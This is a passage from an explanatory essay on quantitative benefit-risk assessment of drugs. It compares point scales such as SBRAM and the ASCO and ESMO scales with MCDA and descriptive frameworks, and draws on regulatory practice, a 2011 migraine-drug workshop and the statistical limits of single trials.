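This calculation is a form of weighted net clinical benefit, which multiplies each difference in rates by a weight and adds up the results. IMI PROTECT's *What are the key messages?* describes it as a special case of MCDA in which all outcomes are rates and equal changes in a rate count equally, and as arguably easier to explain in simple cases. When those conditions hold, it is usually a better choice than a point scale because it takes about as long and avoids rounding error.

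IMI PROTECT doesn't recommend SBRAM, a simplified scheme with weights of 1 to 3, for late-stage trials or marketed drugs. It cites criticism that simple scores separate options poorly and may increase bias. SBRAM is meant for drug companies to use during development. A drug scores +1, 0 or −1 on each attribute, depending on whether it is better than, equivalent to or worse than its comparator. The data for each attribute must come from a single trial. The team that tried SBRAM on telithromycin found the statistical work demanding and noted that SBRAM couldn't use pooled results.

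That conclusion doesn't apply to every point scale. If both differences are clear, SBRAM gives the same +1 to a drug that cures 3 more patients per hundred and to one that cures 30 more. A scale with five bands would give them different scores. The researchers also say they didn't test SBRAM extensively.

The newest advice comes from health technology assessment, the evaluation of treatments for public funding. In *Quantitative analytical frameworks for benefit-risk assessment in health technology assessment*, Suzumura, Bortoluzzi and colleagues (2026) consider a formal calculation unnecessary when a treatment brings more benefit and less risk than the alternative. A calculation becomes useful, and sometimes crucial, when the treatment increases both benefits and risks and the balance depends on people's preferences. The researchers stress that quantitative models don't produce automatic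 decisions.

Their choice of model depends on time, which a point scale usually ignores. For acute illness over a short period, they recommend a decision tree, which lists every possible course of events with its probability. For a chronic disease in which events can recur, they suggest a Markov model, which divides time into cycles and moves patients between states such as healthy, ill and dead. MCDA suits conflicting criteria and groups with different preferences. Weighing a rash in the first week and kidney failure in the tenth year would need a model that includes time, however many bands a scale had.

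Even a full analysis can be sensitive to small changes. *Methodological comparisons for benefit-risk assessment in complex decision-making* (E, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied eight methods to rimonabant, a weight-loss drug approved in Europe in 2006 and withdrawn in January 2009 because of serious psychiatric effects. For the multi-criteria decision analysis, physicians, regulators and statisticians on the team rated the importance of each attribute from 0 to 10. With the regulatory weights, a small adjustment changed the preferred treatment. With the lay weights, which came from the statisticians, rimonabant scored higher than placebo and moderate changes made little difference.

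E and colleagues present these weights only as an illustration. The weights come from direct ratings of importance, which barely respond to the range of results, so the exercise left out the laborious part of a full analysis. They conclude that no single method suits every decision, and recommend combining a descriptive framework with a quantitative one.

Regulators in Europe and North America work roughly this way. Chisholm, Sharry and Phillips (2022) report in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Benefit-Risk Analysis by National Regulatory Authorities* that the European Medicines Agency uses an eight-step descriptive framework, PrOACT-URL, and includes a table of effects in its assessment reports. It adds multi-criteria decision analysis when a decision is complex. The agency's own review of methods had concluded that a qualitative approach may be enough for simpler decisions, and that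 any quantitative model needs a qualitative framework first.

One company used both a point scale and a full analysis when it asked European regulators to extend the use of a human papillomavirus vaccine to preventing anal cancer. Its model gave vaccination 66 points and no vaccination 46, and changing the inputs made little difference.

The FDA describes in words the disease, the existing treatments, the benefit, and the risk and how to manage it. It completed its guidance on benefit-risk assessment in October 2023. According to Chisholm and colleagues, the agency first used MCDA for a drug decision on ticagrelor, which prevents clots but causes bleeding. It was deciding whether to approve the drug for patients with coronary artery disease who hadn't yet had a heart attack. Experts weighted six outcomes, three of them types of bleeding, and the model supported approval for patients at high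 risk.

All the ticagrelor results came from one trial, THEMIS, so a single study can justify a full analysis if the trade-off is hard enough. Chisholm and colleagues want regulators to adopt MCDA more widely, but both of their examples ended in approval. The examples therefore don't show whether using a model would lead regulators to reject a drug they were inclined to accept.

### Three groups and a migraine drug

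At a workshop in 2011, three groups of about 18 people from drug companies, regulators and universities had four hours to decide which doses of the same imaginary migraine drug to approve. The drug was a triptan. Triptans narrow blood vessels, and doctors avoid them in patients at risk of heart disease. The groups received results from an invented one-year trial in people with one or two risk factors for heart disease. The trial compared a low dose, a high dose and an anti-inflammatory painkiller, with 1,000 patients on each.

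Two groups used BRAT, a descriptive framework in which people choose outcomes, arrange them in a tree and chart the differences between treatments, without calculating a total. These groups could then assign points informally. The third group used multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA).

| Group | Method | Doses approved |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly industry | BRAT, then points | Both |
| Mostly regulators | BRAT, then points | Low dose only |
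| Mixed | MCDA | Both |

The two groups that used the same method disagreed with each other, but one of them agreed with the third group, which used a different method. The members' backgrounds may have mattered more than the method, although three groups are too few to show it.

The MCDA group's model gave the high dose 60 points, the low dose 51, the painkiller 46 and placebo 33. The group calculated that heart attacks on the high dose would have had to rise from 16 to 45 per 1,000 patient-years before the painkiller scored higher. The 95% interval around 16 is about 9 to 26, so chance in the trial couldn't plausibly account for such a rise. But the group had set its range at 8 to 16, and the calculation assumes that every heart attack beyond 16 counts the same as those within the range.

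The industry group's points were quicker to produce than the MCDA weights. The members gave 100 points to one extra heart attack per 1,000 patient-years, then rated a change of one percentage point in each other outcome against it. Tying each rating to a stated amount avoids the usual mistake of rating importance in the abstract. With the MCDA weights converted to the same units, the correlation between the two groups' weights was 0.96, but it fell to 0.53 without heart attacks, so the two methods agreed on the most important outcome and differed considerably on the rest.

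A fixed scale would have missed the most useful part of the session, which was hearing from participants who had migraine. By chance, each group included three or four. Several members of the regulators' group had expected to reject the drug within half an hour because of the heart attacks, but they used the full four hours after hearing what migraine attacks were like. The industry group dropped "pain-free" from the list of outcomes because its migraine sufferers considered it unrealistic. The drug was imaginary, so there was no correct answer to show which group was right.

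### What no score can get out of one study

Suppose that none of 300 patients in a trial has a particular harm. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no cases is (1 − p)^300. This is 5% when p is almost exactly 1%, so a harm that affects one patient in a hundred would still fail to appear in about one such trial out of twenty. For n patients, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

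With 120 patients on the invented cancer drug, a trial can rule out only harms more common than about 2.5%. To have a 95% chance of seeing one case of aplastic anaemia from felbamate, which occurs in about 1 in 4,000 patients, investigators would need to treat about 12,000 people. A score that gives no points for an unseen harm treats its rate as zero, so a drug can look safer because its trial was small. If a drug causes a severe reaction in 0.5% of patients and the control never does, a trial with 120 patients on the drug has a 45% chance of recording a case and triggering ASCO's 1.5 toxicity points. With 600 patients on the drug, the chance is 95%.

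Enrolling more patients doesn't help detect a harm that takes years to develop. A trial that follows everyone for one year will find no cases of a cancer that starts in the third year, whether it enrols 300 people or 30,000. Benefits can also fade over time, which the 12-week results in the efalizumab model wouldn't show.

Other studies may have different results from the one being scored. Suppose a second trial of the invented cancer drug, with 400 deaths, finds a hazard ratio of 0.95 instead of 0.75. Chance could explain the difference between the trials. Weighting each by its number of deaths gives a pooled ratio of 0.88, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.03. Median survival on the drug is then about 13.7 months instead of 16. If the harms stay the same, the drug's score falls to 7 on the 20-point scale, compared with 10 for standard care. In the continuous model, it falls to 0.37, compared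 with 0.43 for standard care.

The results of the two trials have to be pooled before they are scored, because averaging their points would give the smaller trial as much influence as the larger and would combine results that had already been rounded. If the trials differ by more than chance can explain, someone has to find out why. The patients or the control treatments may have differed. None of this requires a full analysis, since a reader can put a pooled result into the bands as easily as the result of a single trial.

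Single trials may soon matter more. US law has allowed approval on one good trial with supporting evidence since 1997, but the FDA usually relied on two. In February 2026, two of its leaders, Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, announced that one would be enough (Beaney, 2026, *FDA to allow one pivotal trial instead of two for drug approval*). The FDA published draft guidance in June, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), interprets the draft as making one trial with confirmatory evidence the default.

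Under the draft, a company generally needs either a highly persuasive trial or strong confirmatory evidence. A highly persuasive trial measures outcomes such as death or irreversible illness, enrols a broad range of patients, uses current standard care as the control, and finds consistent results across outcomes and subgroups. Strong confirmatory evidence usually means good trials of the same drug in a closely related disease, or of similar drugs.

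The FDA also warns that the usual significance level may not be strict enough for a single trial of a drug that seemed unlikely to work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tested drugs work, and each gets one trial with 90% power and a 2.5% chance of a false positive. About 90 working drugs and 22 useless ones give significant results, so about a fifth of the significant results are false positives. If every drug had to succeed in two trials, 81 working drugs would pass and, on average, fewer than one useless drug. None of the ready-made scales accounts for how likely the drug was to work before the trial.

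The FDA notes that a trial large enough to show that a drug works may have too few patients, or treat them for too short a time, to show that the drug is safe, so a larger, longer or additional trial may be necessary. A drug could therefore have enough evidence to be placed in one of ESMO's survival bands but far too little for a fair toxicity score.

### The case for points and the case against

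The most obvious argument for a point scale is that it is quick. A doctor with ten minutes will not run a decision conference, and without points will often do no calculation at all. Points can also make decisions more consistent, because a committee that scores every drug on the same form has to explain why it treated two similar drugs differently.

In *Appropriate design and reporting of superiority, equivalence and non-inferiority clinical trials*, Totton, Julious and colleagues (2023) give six reasons for using a benefit-risk method within a trial. These include consistency, important outcomes that point in opposite directions, wanting patients' preferences to influence the result, and openness about subjective recommendations. Their advice is for publicly funded trials and came from a survey, a review and a two-day expert workshop. They leave open which method is best.

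The consistency is only as good as the form, however, since people have scored the same treatment differently on both ASCO's and ESMO's scales.

The stronger argument for a point scale is that outsiders can check it, which they can't do when committee members weigh benefits and harms in their heads. ASCO received more than 400 comments on the first version of its scale, and some identified real faults in the arithmetic, such as a band so wide that the number of severe side effects could rise by half without the drug losing a point. Commenters could find this because ASCO had published the cut-points.

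Critics of point scales say that a result such as 11 to 10 looks like a measurement when the difference may be within the range of chance and rounding. IMI PROTECT considers a similar objection to all quantitative models, that a single number gives a false impression of simplicity. The researchers answer that people should interpret the number only in light of the preferences that went into it, not as a universal truth. They suggest presenting only the qualitative analysis or adding an explanation where readers are likely to misunderstand the number.

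That answer works well for a full analysis, in which the people who gave the preferences can see and change them. It works less well for a ready-made scale, because most users don't know what trade-offs its designer made. Designers could fix much of this by printing what a point is worth. On the 20-point scale, 12 points cover 10 months of median survival and 2 points cover 50 percentage points of nerve damage. Lasting nerve damage in 25 more patients per hundred lowers the score by one point, the same as losing about 25 days of median survival. Patients who find that trade-off unacceptable can then change the points before adding them up.
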